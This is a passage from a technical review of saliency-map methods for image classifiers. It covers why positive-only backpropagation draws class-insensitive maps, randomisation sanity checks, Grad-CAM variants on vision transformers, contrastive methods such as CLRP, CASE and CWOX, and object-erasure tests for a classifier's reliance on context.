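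Negative entries don't always prevent convergence. A version of relevance propagation that gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of 1 still converged. DeepLIFT did not, because its linear layers can turn positive relevance into negative relevance and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed only that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that the interaction between signs preserves information about the class.

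The problem also doesn't arise for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, CAM or Grad-CAM, or for methods such as occlusion and LIME that only change the input and observe the output. Relevance propagation with its basic signed rule avoids it too, because its result in ReLU networks with max-pooling equals the gradient multiplied by the input. Any of these methods may still produce a poor map for other reasons.

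The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU acts on the backward signal, so a fixed matrix can't describe the method. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a single explanation for both kinds of method in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They show that discarding negative terms makes the backward signal at each layer resemble that layer's activations, which makes the signal at the layer below resemble its activations, and so on down to the input, where the signal resembles the image. Their version of the reconstruction theorem requires only that the weights' directions be evenly spread, not that the weights be Gaussian. In tests on VGG-16, non-Gaussian weights with evenly spread directions reproduced the image about as well as Gaussian ones, and weights without this property did significantly worse.

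Zheng and colleagues also found that setting most of the weights in the top layers to zero changed the maps far more than randomising the weights did. They take this as evidence against the rank-one account, because they read it as predicting that no alteration to the top layers would change the maps. But removing nearly all the weights can easily produce zero or orthogonal columns, which the theorem excludes, so the result is compatible with both accounts.

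### Restoring the negative signals

If some methods draw the same map for every class because they discard negative signals, restoring those signals should make the maps differ. Khakzar and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. They drew maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes, then compared the two maps by computing the rank correlation between descriptions of their local edges.

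| Method | Positive-biased version | Version with both signs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation and plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 0.72 |

(RectGrad passes a signal back only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. The version with both signs applies the threshold to the size of the product.)

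Each row changes only the treatment of signs, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment. Khakzar and colleagues describe the altered version in the Grad-CAM row as positive aggregation, but it takes absolute values of the gradients instead of discarding the negative ones. Evidence against a class therefore counts as evidence for it. If we treat the four units of the small network as feature maps, this version's map for "dog" gives 12 to the dog region and 14 to the cat region, and its map for "cat" gives them 21 and 8, so each map peaks on the wrong animal.

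Grad-CAM++, which sets negative gradients to zero before adding them up, had a correlation of 0.37. Ordinary Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, using a ReLU, but only after summing over features, when positive and negative contributions have already cancelled. At the four earlier blocks of the network, the absolute-value version's correlation rose to between 0.94 and 0.99, and its sharp-looking maps mostly traced the edges of everything in the photograph.

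The signed versions are more class-specific, but they still do poorly. Khakzar and colleagues warn that plain gradients still look insensitive to the class on many images. For relevance propagation, using the wrong class's map lowered the signed version's score in the pointing game by 6.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the positive-only version. Negative signals seem necessary for backpropagation to produce a class-specific map, but they don't guarantee one.

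### Randomising the network's weights

Researchers often detect the same fault without changing the class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the map changed. In the cascading version, they started with the last layer and worked back until every layer was random. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

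When layers of the network were randomized, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM didn't. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided maps identical even after the early layers were randomized. In their own run, the maps still stayed the same when only the last layer was randomized, so the main finding holds.

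Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for such a network than for one trained on the true labels. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit.

Randomising the last layer is similar to switching the class. If that layer is linear, switching from "dog" to "cat" replaces the "dog" weights with the "cat" weights, while randomisation replaces the "dog" weights with random ones. A method that reconstructs the image, or whose backward matrices have collapsed to rank one, will draw nearly the same map after either replacement.

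When randomisation reaches the backbone, a method can pass the randomisation test and still fail the test of whether its maps differ between classes, or the reverse. A map of the backbone's overall activity would change if someone randomised the backbone, but it would be the same for every class. The object detector imagined for the pointing game would produce a different map for each class, but randomising the backbone would not change those maps.

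As with the class-switch test, the choice of similarity measure can decide the result. For Integrated Gradients, Adebayo and colleagues found that the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were random. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a vision transformer. After full randomisation, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the two maps shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, close to the 10% expected by chance. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the map would have failed the test. Cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values because it can stay high even when the most important patches change.

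The theory doesn't predict every result either. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of diseased apple leaves, maps made before and after randomising the classifier's last layer had a correlation of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, so its signals shouldn't converge. The program may have dropped the signs of the gradients, as many do, which could explain the result. The sample was also small, at 40 images.

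### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods. They prove that maps of unrelated noise get nearly the best possible score under structural similarity (SSIM). Plain gradients are noisy, so noise may explain part of their good result.

They also point out that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when the upper layers are randomised. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the layers above do. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals around each block of layers, and the logits after randomising one late layer were still clearly correlated with the original ones. A map that changed completely would be misleading in that case, because the network had changed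 only partly.

The point about the lake applies to the class-switch test too. Regions that the features don't respond to are unimportant for every class, which raises the correlation between faithful maps of different classes. Some of the 0.44 correlation for plain gradients may come from such regions.

Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and tracked the network's output. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. This result is a serious objection to discarding a method because of the randomisation test alone, but it is much weaker evidence about class sensitivity. In a photograph with one main object, an outline of that object can do well on the blurring test whichever class it was drawn for.

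*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes the check depends on the images. The paper used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared trained networks with random ones. Guided backpropagation passed because its maps for the trained networks concentrated on the relevant object. This result is consistent with the reconstruction account, because trained convolutional layers filter out irrelevant patches and guided backpropagation reproduces what gets through. The method can therefore show which content a network has learned to keep without showing which class that content supports.

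Two maps can also look alike even though the calculations behind them differ. *Playing the Network Backward* treats relevance propagation as a collection of weighted paths from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between two such collections. This distance distinguished trained networks from partly randomised ones even when the maps stayed similar. The class or the weights may therefore affect the backward pass in ways that someone who sees only the map cannot detect.

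### Attention maps in vision transformers

In vision transformers, a map can be the same for every class for a simpler reason: its formula doesn't contain the class. A standard vision transformer adds a class token to the image patches, and the classification head reads only that token. At each layer, an attention matrix $A_l$ records how much each token draws on every other. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, usually in the form

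$$\text{Rollout} = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_l = \tfrac12(A_l + I),$$

where the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the skip connections. The row for the class token becomes the map, and no logit enters the calculation.

In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) used rollout on photographs with one labelled bird each, knowing that it draws the same map for every class. They argued that the map still shows where the network gathers information. That is reasonable, but the map can't explain why the network chose one species over another. They therefore also used a gradient-weighted version, which combines each attention value with the gradient of the target logit with respect to that value.

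Gradient-weighted rollout depends on the class through the gradient, but common versions set negative products to zero before averaging over the attention heads. This positive-only aggregation could remove some of the class information that the gradient supplied, so the method needs the class-switch test as much as any other.

Grad-CAM also uses a class gradient, but on a transformer the name can refer to more than one calculation. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that had done so, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks.

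The audit lists six places in each transformer block that could supply the "feature maps", including the normalised tokens at the start of the block, the attention matrix, and the block's final output. The weights can come from the gradient at the class token or from the average gradient over the patches. Across its 12 layers, a ViT-B/16 therefore has well over 100 possible Grad-CAM maps for one image and class. For a photograph of a terrier, some of these maps marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

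One of these choices, taking the patch tokens after the attention step in the last block, can make the map nearly blank. The patch tokens no longer affect the logit at that point, because the head uses only the class token. Their gradients are zero, so averaging them gives every feature a weight of zero for every class. Taking the normalised tokens from the start of the same block avoids this, because the class token still attends to them. Two papers could therefore report opposite class-switch results for "Grad-CAM" on the same network, and both results could be correct for the version used.

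## Subtracting evidence shared with other classes

Positive-only propagation rules produce nearly the same map for every class, and even an exact map of the "dog" logit can highlight a cat. One remedy for both problems is to subtract a second map, made for a rival class or for "not dog". ContrastiveCAM does this with the exact maps of a linear head. Other methods apply the idea to relevance propagation, gradients and almost any finished map, and they differ considerably in what they subtract.

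### Subtracting a map for "not elephant"

Excitation backpropagation places a total of 1 on the chosen class and passes it down the network along positive weights. Zhang and colleagues made it contrastive by adding an imaginary output for, say, "not elephant", which has the same weights as "elephant" with the signs reversed. Let $v$ and $\bar v$ be the signals that these two outputs send to the layer below, and let $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ be the non-negative matrices that carry a signal the rest of the way down. The map is

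$$C = \max\big(0,\; Z_1 Z_2\cdots Z_n\,(v-\bar v)\big).$$

In the four-unit network traced by hand earlier, the map for "dog" assigns 0.60 of its total to the dog region and 0.40 to the cat region. For "not dog", the weights of −1 and −4 become 1 and 4, so units 2 and 4 contribute 3 and 8, and the split is 0.27 to 0.73. Subtracting gives 0.33 for the dog region and −0.33 for the cat region. The same steps for "cat" give −0.26 for the dog region and 0.26 for the cat region. The two maps were identical up to scale before subtraction, but now each peaks on the right animal because subtraction restores the evidence against each class.

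Subtraction can also work in a deep network, where the signals for different classes become more alike as they pass down through the layers. Both signals start with a total of 1 and each layer preserves that total, so subtracting one from the other cancels what they share. In the earlier example with five mixing layers, the final difference is (0.01, −0.01), which has the same pattern as the difference at the top. After software rescales this difference for display, it looks as strong as any other map, although it represents only about 1% of the relevance.

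The cancellation depends on equal totals, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments support this. With GoogLeNet on the difficult VOC photographs, the full method scored 72.3% in the pointing game. When they removed the normalisation that keeps the totals equal, the score fell to 41.6%, slightly below the 42.6% for always pointing at the centre of the image. On COCO, which has more categories and more crowded scenes, the contrastive version raised GoogLeNet's score from 43.6% to 53.8% and VGG16's from 39.5% to 49.6%.

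Subtraction helps only methods that discard negative signals. On the difficult VOC photographs, it raised deconvolution from 49.4% to 67.7% but left CAM at 61.9%. CAM's map for "not elephant" is its "elephant" map with the signs reversed, so subtracting it doubles every value. If a method maps only the size of the gradient, the two maps are identical and subtracting one from the other leaves a blank map.

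This calculation compares the evidence for "elephant" with the evidence against it. It uses no other class's weights, so it doesn't really compare classes. A snow leopard's face would stay in the "snow leopard" map even if it supported "tiger" just as strongly.

### Subtracting the relevance of all other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, brought the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. They first drew ordinary relevance maps on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet for each image's top three classes and for a random group of ten others, and found the maps almost identical. Their contrastive version, CLRP, is

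$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}),$$

where $R$ is the target's relevance map and $R_{\text{dual}}$ is a map with the same total for an opposing concept. They tried two opposing concepts. One reverses the target's weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. The other takes the target's score, shares it equally among all the other classes and propagates it from there, so other classes do affect the map.

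On photographs of zebras and elephants together, ordinary relevance propagation marked both animals for either class, while both forms of CLRP marked only the named animal. To measure the effect, Gu and colleagues replaced a 9 by 9 patch at each map's highest point with the average pixel values of the dataset and recorded how far the correct class's activation fell:

| Network | Random patch | Relevance propagation | CLRP, other classes | CLRP, reversed weights | Guided backpropagation |
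|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.184 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 | 0.448 |

CLRP improved on ordinary relevance propagation, but only slightly on VGG16, where guided backpropagation did best. Guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for every class, so this test can't be measuring class specificity. The test uses only the map for the correct class, on ImageNet photographs that mostly show one main object.

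Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar. In the version that uses other classes, this happens because the target's score is shared equally among them. With a thousand classes, each of the other 999 receives about 0.1% of the score. The method therefore subtracts almost nothing for "foxhound" from a "beagle" map, even though "foxhound" is the class most likely to share evidence with "beagle".

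### Weighting rivals by their probabilities

Lerma and Lucas's formula for the gradient of the probability already contains a better weighting, because it favours the most probable rivals. To derive it, start from the logarithm of the target's probability,

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log\sum_r e^{S_r},$$

where the sum includes the target. Differentiating the last term gives each class's logit gradient times that class's probability:

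$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_r P_r\,\nabla S_r.$$

Since $\nabla P_c = P_c\,\nabla\log P_c$,

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_r P_r\,\nabla S_r\Big).$$

The gradient of the probability is therefore $P_c$ times the gap between the target's logit gradient and the probability-weighted mean of all the logit gradients. Moving the target's own term out of the sum gives

$$\nabla P_c = P_c(1-P_c)\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_{r\neq c}\alpha_r\,\nabla S_r\Big), \qquad \alpha_r = \frac{P_r}{1-P_c}.$$

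The weights $\alpha_r$ sum to 1. The expression in the large brackets is the weighted contrast that Wang and Wang proposed in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022). They point out that computing it doesn't require a separate map for each class. For Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, or for input-times-gradient, starting the backward pass at the probability instead of the logit gives this contrast map up to scale.

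They compared the weighted contrast with two simpler ones on a network that distinguishes 200 bird species. Subtracting the plain average of all the other classes' maps hardly changed the Grad-CAM map, which fits the earlier calculation that softmax training leaves the average map close to zero. Subtracting only the map of the strongest competing class made the maps for the top two classes exact opposites and left out the third class. In one photograph, a bird's head supported both the most likely species, "groove-billed ani", and the third most likely, "shiny cowbird", but only the weighted contrast showed that it supported the cowbird more.

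Their main experiment used VGG-16 on five collections of similar-looking classes. They took images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, kept only the regions that a map marked as positive or negative for that class, and blurred the rest. They then measured the second class's share of the combined probability of the top two. A good contrastive map should raise this share when the positive regions remain and lower it when the negative regions remain. The results for Grad-CAM were:

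| Images | Share before | Positive kept, ordinary | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, ordinary | Negative kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 29% | 41% | 78% | 42% | 14% |
| Aircraft | 31% | 62% | 83% | 35% | 15% |
| Food | 29% | 67% | 89% | 32% | 9% |
| Flowers | 29% | 54% | 81% | 37% | 11% |
| Cars | 28% | 55% | 83% | 41% | 10% |

With the ordinary map, keeping the regions that supposedly count against the second class raised that class's share on all five collections. Blurring out most of the useful detail would tend to push the share towards 50%, so the ordinary map's 41% and 42% for birds may reflect little more than damage to the picture. The weighted map moved the share in the right direction every time, and well past 50% when the positive regions remained. This is good evidence that it identifies what separates the top two classes.

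The opening example is a photograph of a black-footed albatross that the network misclassified as a northern fulmar, giving "albatross" a probability of 0.221. Blurring the regions the ordinary map marked as negative for "albatross" lowered that probability below 0.05. Blurring the regions the weighted map marked as negative raised it to 0.835.

Another experiment in "Why Not Other Classes" nudged every pixel slightly according to the sign of its gradient, and the weighted version raised the target's probability most on all nine networks. This is weaker evidence, because the weighted version follows the gradient of the probability, which is by definition the best local guide to raising it. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* obtained similar results overall, although its heat maps did not look like the published ones.

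*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) had already used probabilities to improve on CLRP. It gives an example in which CLRP's penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of a hidden unit, so the relevance lands on the wrong input. Its method starts relevance propagation from the softmax gradient, which is $P_c(1-P_c)$ for the target and $-P_cP_r$ for each rival. These values add up to zero, so shared relevance can cancel. Wang and Wang object that this choice is poorly justified. One reason to agree is that relevance propagation scales each class's map to its starting total, which amounts to dividing the map of the logit by the logit. A rival with a logit of 10 therefore has its map divided by 10, but the gradient of the probability includes no such division.

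### Nearly certain predictions

When the classifier is nearly certain, the factor $P_c(1-P_c)$ is tiny. Rescaling the map usually hides this, but rounding can remove part of the map's content. If the target's log-odds against all other classes combined are 18, its probability rounds to exactly 1 in the single-precision arithmetic that most programs use. The usual backward calculation then multiplies the target's gradient by zero, while the other classes' gradients keep their tiny but non-zero weights. After rescaling, the map shows only what counts against the other classes.

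The fix is to explain the log-odds instead:

$$\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = S_c - \log\sum_{r\neq c}e^{S_r}.$$

The gradient of the right-hand side equals the weighted contrast, without the small factor. A program should compute it from the logits, because $1-P_c$ may round to zero.

### CASE's projection

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, also uses the gradients of other classes, but it doesn't simply subtract them. For each class, it looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with it on held-out images. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the last feature maps and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of those three classes, CASE computes

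$$g_c^{\perp} = g_c - \frac{\langle g_c,\bar g\rangle}{\|\bar g\|^2+\epsilon}\,\bar g,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This removes the part of $g_c$ that lies along the direction of $\bar g$. CASE then multiplies the rest by the activations, adds up over features and sets negative values to zero.

A network with two features and two image locations, P and Q, is enough to compare projection with subtraction. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) at P and (1, 3) at Q. At both locations, the target's gradient is (2, 1) and the rival's is (1, 1). The target's plain map is then 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 at P and 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 at Q, and the rival's is 4 at both. Subtracting the rival's map from the target's gives 3 at P and 1 at Q, so the evidence at both locations favours the target.

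For the projection, the inner product of the two gradients is 3 and the squared length of the rival's gradient is 2, so CASE subtracts 1.5 times the rival's gradient. This leaves (0.5, −0.5) and gives a map with values of 1 at P and −1 at Q. Clipping then sets the value at Q to zero, even though Q favours the target over the rival.

The table repeats the calculation for other gradients and shows the maps before clipping.

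| Target's gradient | Rival's gradient | Plain map at P, Q | Subtraction | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 7, 5 | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 3) | 9, 11 | 3, 1 | 2.4, 0 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 7, 5 | −1, −3 | 1, −1 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 8, 8 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | 5, −1 | 10, −2 | 0, 0 |

The second row adds (0, 2) to both gradients, which raises both logits by 8 and leaves the predictions unchanged. Subtraction gives the same map as before, but projection gives a different one, so CASE's map can depend on a quantity that has no effect on the predictions.

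In the third row, the rival's gradient is twice as large as in the first, which raises its logit from 8 to 16, above the target's 12. Both locations now favour the rival, as subtraction shows. The projection hasn't changed, because it uses only the direction of the rival's gradient, not its length. A positive value in a CASE map therefore doesn't mean that the location favours the target.

The last two rows give blank maps. In one, the two classes respond to the same features, but the target responds twice as strongly. In the other, the classes respond in exactly opposite ways. This evidence separates them very clearly, but the projection removes it because it lies along the rival's direction. A two-class softmax network should come close to this second case, because ordinary training keeps the sum of the two weight vectors close to zero, which makes the two classes' gradients nearly opposite.

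Williamson and colleagues checked for blank maps by measuring the fraction of the gradient's length that remained after the projection. None of 4,774 maps fell below one ten-thousandth. This rules out exact collapse on their networks, which had 100 or 1,000 classes, but the threshold is very low. Two gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 would still leave 1.4% of the length, 140 times the threshold. The typical remaining fraction would be more informative than the number of maps near zero.

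CASE passed the class-switch test on every network, but the example suggests that a method can pass without an accurate contrast. If the top two classes are in each other's contrast sets, each map loses much of the direction the classes share, so the maps become less similar. Subtraction suits an engineer who wants to know which locations favour one class over the other.

### Comparing all the maps at each pixel

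Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compare finished maps and need no access to the method that drew them. *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, the project page for the work's first version, gives the steps. Compute a map $A_k$ for each of $K$ classes, and apply a softmax across the classes separately at every pixel $p$:

$$M_c(p) = \frac{e^{A_c(p)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{A_k(p)}}.$$

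Then multiply the target's map by $M_c$, and set to zero every pixel where $M_c$ doesn't exceed $1/K$ by more than 0.005.

In the two-location example, the target's map was 7 and 5 and the rival's was 4 and 4. The softmax gives the target 0.95 at P and 0.73 at Q, so the final map is 6.7 and 3.7. The method selects and reweights pixels but doesn't subtract the shared evidence from them, so that evidence can still change their brightness. For example, adding (0, 2) to both gradients doesn't change the softmax weights or the choice of pixels, because the weights depend only on the differences between the two maps. But it raises the target's map to 9 and 11, and the final map to 8.6 and 8.0.

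The choice of pixels depends on the units of the original map. Dividing every map by 100 shrinks the softmax weights to 0.5075 at P and 0.5025 at Q, so P still passes the threshold but Q does not. The published code multiplies the maps by 10 before the softmax, a step missing from the formula, and Q then passes again. Anyone applying the method to a new kind of map should therefore check how the result changes with this factor.

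The first version tested the method on 2 by 2 grids of ImageNet photographs, with 12,500 images in all. On ResNet-50, the share of the map in the correct cell rose by an average of 0.24, with gains of 0.16 to 0.54 for individual methods. For Grad-CAM, this share reached 0.92, and overlap with the correct cell (shared area divided by total area) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Precision, the share of marked pixels that lie in the correct cell, rose from 0.25 to 0.83 for guided backpropagation and from 0.39 to 0.84 for its product with Grad-CAM. The February 2026 version reports up to twofold improvements across 18 methods and seven architectures.

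A precision of 0.25 is what chance would give, so the large rise for guided backpropagation implies that the slight differences between its maps still contain information about the class. But inside the selected area, the method displays the original guided backpropagation values, which mostly trace the picture, so the detail there probably isn't specific to the class even though the area is.

Scores on a grid also depend on which classes enter the softmax. If they are the four classes in the grid, the method only has to find which of four maps is highest at each pixel. A user with an ordinary photograph has no list of the classes it contains. Repeating the test with a few dozen classes that are not in the grid added to the softmax would show how much the scores depend on having that list.

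The list of classes also determines whether shared evidence appears in the maps. With only "snow leopard" and "tiger" in the softmax, a face that supports both equally gets a weight of 0.5 for each, which does not exceed $1/K = 0.5$, so it disappears from both maps. Adding "airliner" and "teapot", which the face does not support, lowers $1/K$ to 0.25 but leaves the face's weight for each cat close to 0.5, so the face appears in both maps. Walter and colleagues present the ability to show shared features as an advantage, but it can be one only if the reader knows which classes are on the list.

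### Choosing the contrast set

A user who has a particular rival class in mind should use it alone as the contrast set. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) is designed for this case. It multiplies the target's map by the complement of the rival's map (the rival's highest value minus its value at each location) and by a map of where the classifier is confident. A location scores high if it matters for the target but not for the rival. Multiplication behaves differently from subtraction, though. In the two-location example, the rival's map is 4 everywhere, so its complement is zero everywhere and the product is blank. After adding (0, 2) to both gradients, the rival's map is 6 and 10, its complement is 4 and 0, and P reappears in the product.

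A list of commonly confused classes is a reasonable default for a single object when nobody has named a rival, but the list is the same for every photograph of the class. In the photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat, the classes most often confused with "boxer" are probably other short-faced dogs. CASE would then contrast the boxer with dogs that aren't in the picture and ignore the cat. Williamson and colleagues tried contrast sets of one, three, five and ten classes and found that the size had little effect on the overlap between maps or the fall in confidence. Neither measure tests whether the map contrasts the target with the rival that matters in a given image.

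Weighting all classes by probability adapts the contrast set to the image, but the most probable other class may refer to a different object. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, show a photograph of two instruments for which ResNet-50 gave "cello" a probability of 0.839, "acoustic guitar" 0.081, "banjo" 0.036, "violin" 0.021 and "electric guitar" 0.008. In the weighted contrast, "acoustic guitar" gets half the weight and "violin" only 13%. Yet "violin" is the class that competes with "cello" as a label for the instrument on the right, while the guitar and banjo classes refer to the one on the left. The weighted map for "cello" would mostly show where the cello is, and reveal little about why the network preferred "cello" to "violin".

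Their method, CWOX, groups the classes first. It runs the classifier on a large set of images, usually the training set, lists the top labels for each image, and clusters the labels that often appear together. For a new photograph, it then works in two stages:

1. Draw a map for each cluster, treating it as one class with the logit $\log\sum_{c} e^{S_c}$ over its members, and subtract the map for all the other clusters.
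2. Within the area that remains positive, draw a map for each class in the cluster and subtract the map for the cluster's other members.

In the example, the first stage separated the two instruments. The second marked the bottom of the body as evidence for "cello" over "violin", and the middle of the strings as evidence for "violin" over "cello". Xie and colleagues then deleted the highest-ranked pixels and tracked the probability of "cello" times one minus the probability of "violin". The drop score was 0.505 for their two-stage method, 0.309 for the separate Grad-CAM map, and 0.364 for a contrast with all the other top classes at once. These figures come from one photograph, so they don't show how often the method helps.

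Some clusters contain names of different objects rather than competing names for one object. One of ResNet-50's clusters includes both "mouse" and "computer keyboard", which look very different but often share a desk. For that pair, the second stage separates the two objects, so a reader who expects it to show fine details could misread the map.

A set of images can also take the place of the rival's gradient. *DiffCAM* (2025), by Li, Zhao and colleagues, averages each image's feature maps into one vector. If $z$ is the vector of the image under explanation, $\mu$ is the mean vector of the reference images and $S_v$ measures how much those images vary among themselves, the feature weights are

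$$w = S_v^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

DiffCAM gives a feature a large weight if the image differs from the references on that feature and the references have similar values for it. For ImageNet, the references were the 100 most similar class averages. On ResNet-50, DiffCAM's maps had an overlap of 0.534 with the object's bounding box, compared with 0.528 for Grad-CAM and 0.535 for LayerCAM.

DiffCAM does not use the classification head, so it works on networks without one, but it also ignores the head when there is one. If a cello's varnish differs from that of every reference violin, DiffCAM could mark the varnish even if the head gives it no weight. DiffCAM explains how an image differs from other images in the network's features, which may not be why the classifier chose its label.

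### What a contrastive map leaves out

In the two-location example, the target's logit is 12 and the difference map adds up to 4. Subtraction removed the other 8 units because they raised the rival's logit equally. The difference map therefore leaves out two-thirds of the evidence for the target.

Including more classes restores only part of the shared evidence. In the earlier removal example, hiding the snow leopard's face lowered the probability of "snow leopard" more than hiding a patch of spots did, but the weighted contrast ranks the spots above the face. The face added 3 to both cats, and the tiger gets 75% of the weight, so the face scores 3 − 0.75 × 3 = 0.75. The spots added 1 to the snow leopard alone, so they score 1. The weights reflect the rivals' probabilities when the whole animal is visible. Hiding the face gives the 998 unrelated classes a substantial share of the probability,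 and a gradient at the original image can't capture this change.

A contrastive map can also show evidence for the target class in regions that don't raise the target's logit. Suppose a desk contributes 0 to the "dog" logit and −2 to the "cat" logit. The difference is +2, so the map shows the desk as evidence for "dog". This is correct, since the desk does help "dog" to beat "cat", but a reader could easily conclude that the network associates desks with dogs. Plotting the map for "cat" alone, including its negative values, shows that the support comes from the desk lowering the "cat" logit.

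Maps that multiply activations by gradients can show evidence against a class only where features are active. A desk can count as evidence against "cat" because its features lower the "cat" logit. The absence of a cat's slit pupils doesn't appear in the map, even if adding them would have changed the prediction, because a feature with zero activation contributes zero to every class.

Supporters of contrastive maps reply that such omissions are intended, because the map is meant to show "why this and not that". Wang and Vasconcelos give the example of a doctor who is told that a lesion is type A and would naturally ask why it isn't type B. A feature common to both types doesn't answer that question, even if it raised both scores a lot. Xie and colleagues make a similar point with a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "screwdriver" with probability 0.49 and "syringe" with 0.38. The separate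 Grad-CAM maps were too alike for a person to tell which label each belonged to. The contrastive maps marked the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

There is some evidence that people can use such contrasts. In a teaching experiment, Wang and Vasconcelos's explanations helped raise learners' average accuracy from chance to 95%. This shows that the highlighted details were useful for telling the classes apart, but not whether the classifier relied on them.

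For a softmax classifier, the defence is sound because evidence that raises two logits equally can't explain why one is higher than the other. But it holds only if the reader knows which classes the map compares, so the caption should say "snow leopard rather than tiger", not just "snow leopard".

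## Telling a faulty explanation from a classifier that relies on context

Suppose the map for "computer mouse" marks the keyboard beside the mouse. The explanation method may have marked the wrong region, or the classifier may have learned from desk photographs that mice and keyboards appear together, in which case the map is right. The map looks the same either way, so the engineer has to change the photograph and check how the classifier's output changes.

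Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested a multi-label classifier trained on COCO photographs by erasing one object at a time and having a second network fill the hole with plausible background. A classifier that recognises mice should score "mouse" lower when the mouse is erased than when another object is. In more than 90% of the photographs with a mouse, the score was at least as low when some other object was erased. Yet the classifier was good at ranking photographs with mice above those without, with an average precision of 0.88 (1 is perfect).

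The rule is hard to satisfy when a photograph contains many objects. If each erasure changed the score only slightly and at random, a photograph with a mouse and six other objects would still break the rule six times in seven. The result therefore shows that the mouse itself often mattered little, but not that the keyboard mattered a lot. Showing that would require a test of the keyboard specifically.

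### Erasing the neighbour, then the target

1. Run the classifier on the original photograph. Record the target's logit and its margin over a rival name for the same object, such as "remote control" for a mouse.
2. Erase the neighbour, keep the target, and record both numbers again.
3. Erase the target and keep the neighbour.
4. Erase both.
5. Erase an unrelated object of similar size as a control.
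6. Repeat on many photographs, and compare the results with unedited photographs that contain only one of the two objects.

To test whether a multi-label classifier relies on a neighbouring object, it is enough to erase the object and measure the change in the target class's logit. A softmax classifier also requires measuring the change in the margin between the target class's logit and that of a rival class. The erased object's own class is a poor choice of rival because erasing a keyboard, for example, lowers the "keyboard" logit, so the margin of "mouse" over "keyboard" tends to grow even if the classifier never uses keyboards to find mice.

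Step 3 is easy to skip, but it can be the only step that distinguishes two classifiers. The logits for "mouse" below are invented. A positive logit means the classifier reports a mouse.

| Visible | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard | 3 | 3 |
| Mouse only | −1 | −1 |
| Keyboard only | 1 | −3 |
| Neither | −3 | −3 |

Erasing the keyboard lowers the mouse score by 4 units in both classifiers, and neither then detects the mouse. When only the keyboard is visible, A still predicts a mouse but B doesn't. A treats the keyboard itself as evidence of a mouse, while B uses it only to interpret a shape it wouldn't otherwise recognise. A map for B can reasonably mark the keyboard or the mouse, since B's score depends on both being present.

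One of Shetty and colleagues' photographs behaves like A. The classifier's "keyboard" score was 4.67 with the keyboard erased and the monitors visible, but only 1.99 with the keyboard visible and the monitors erased.

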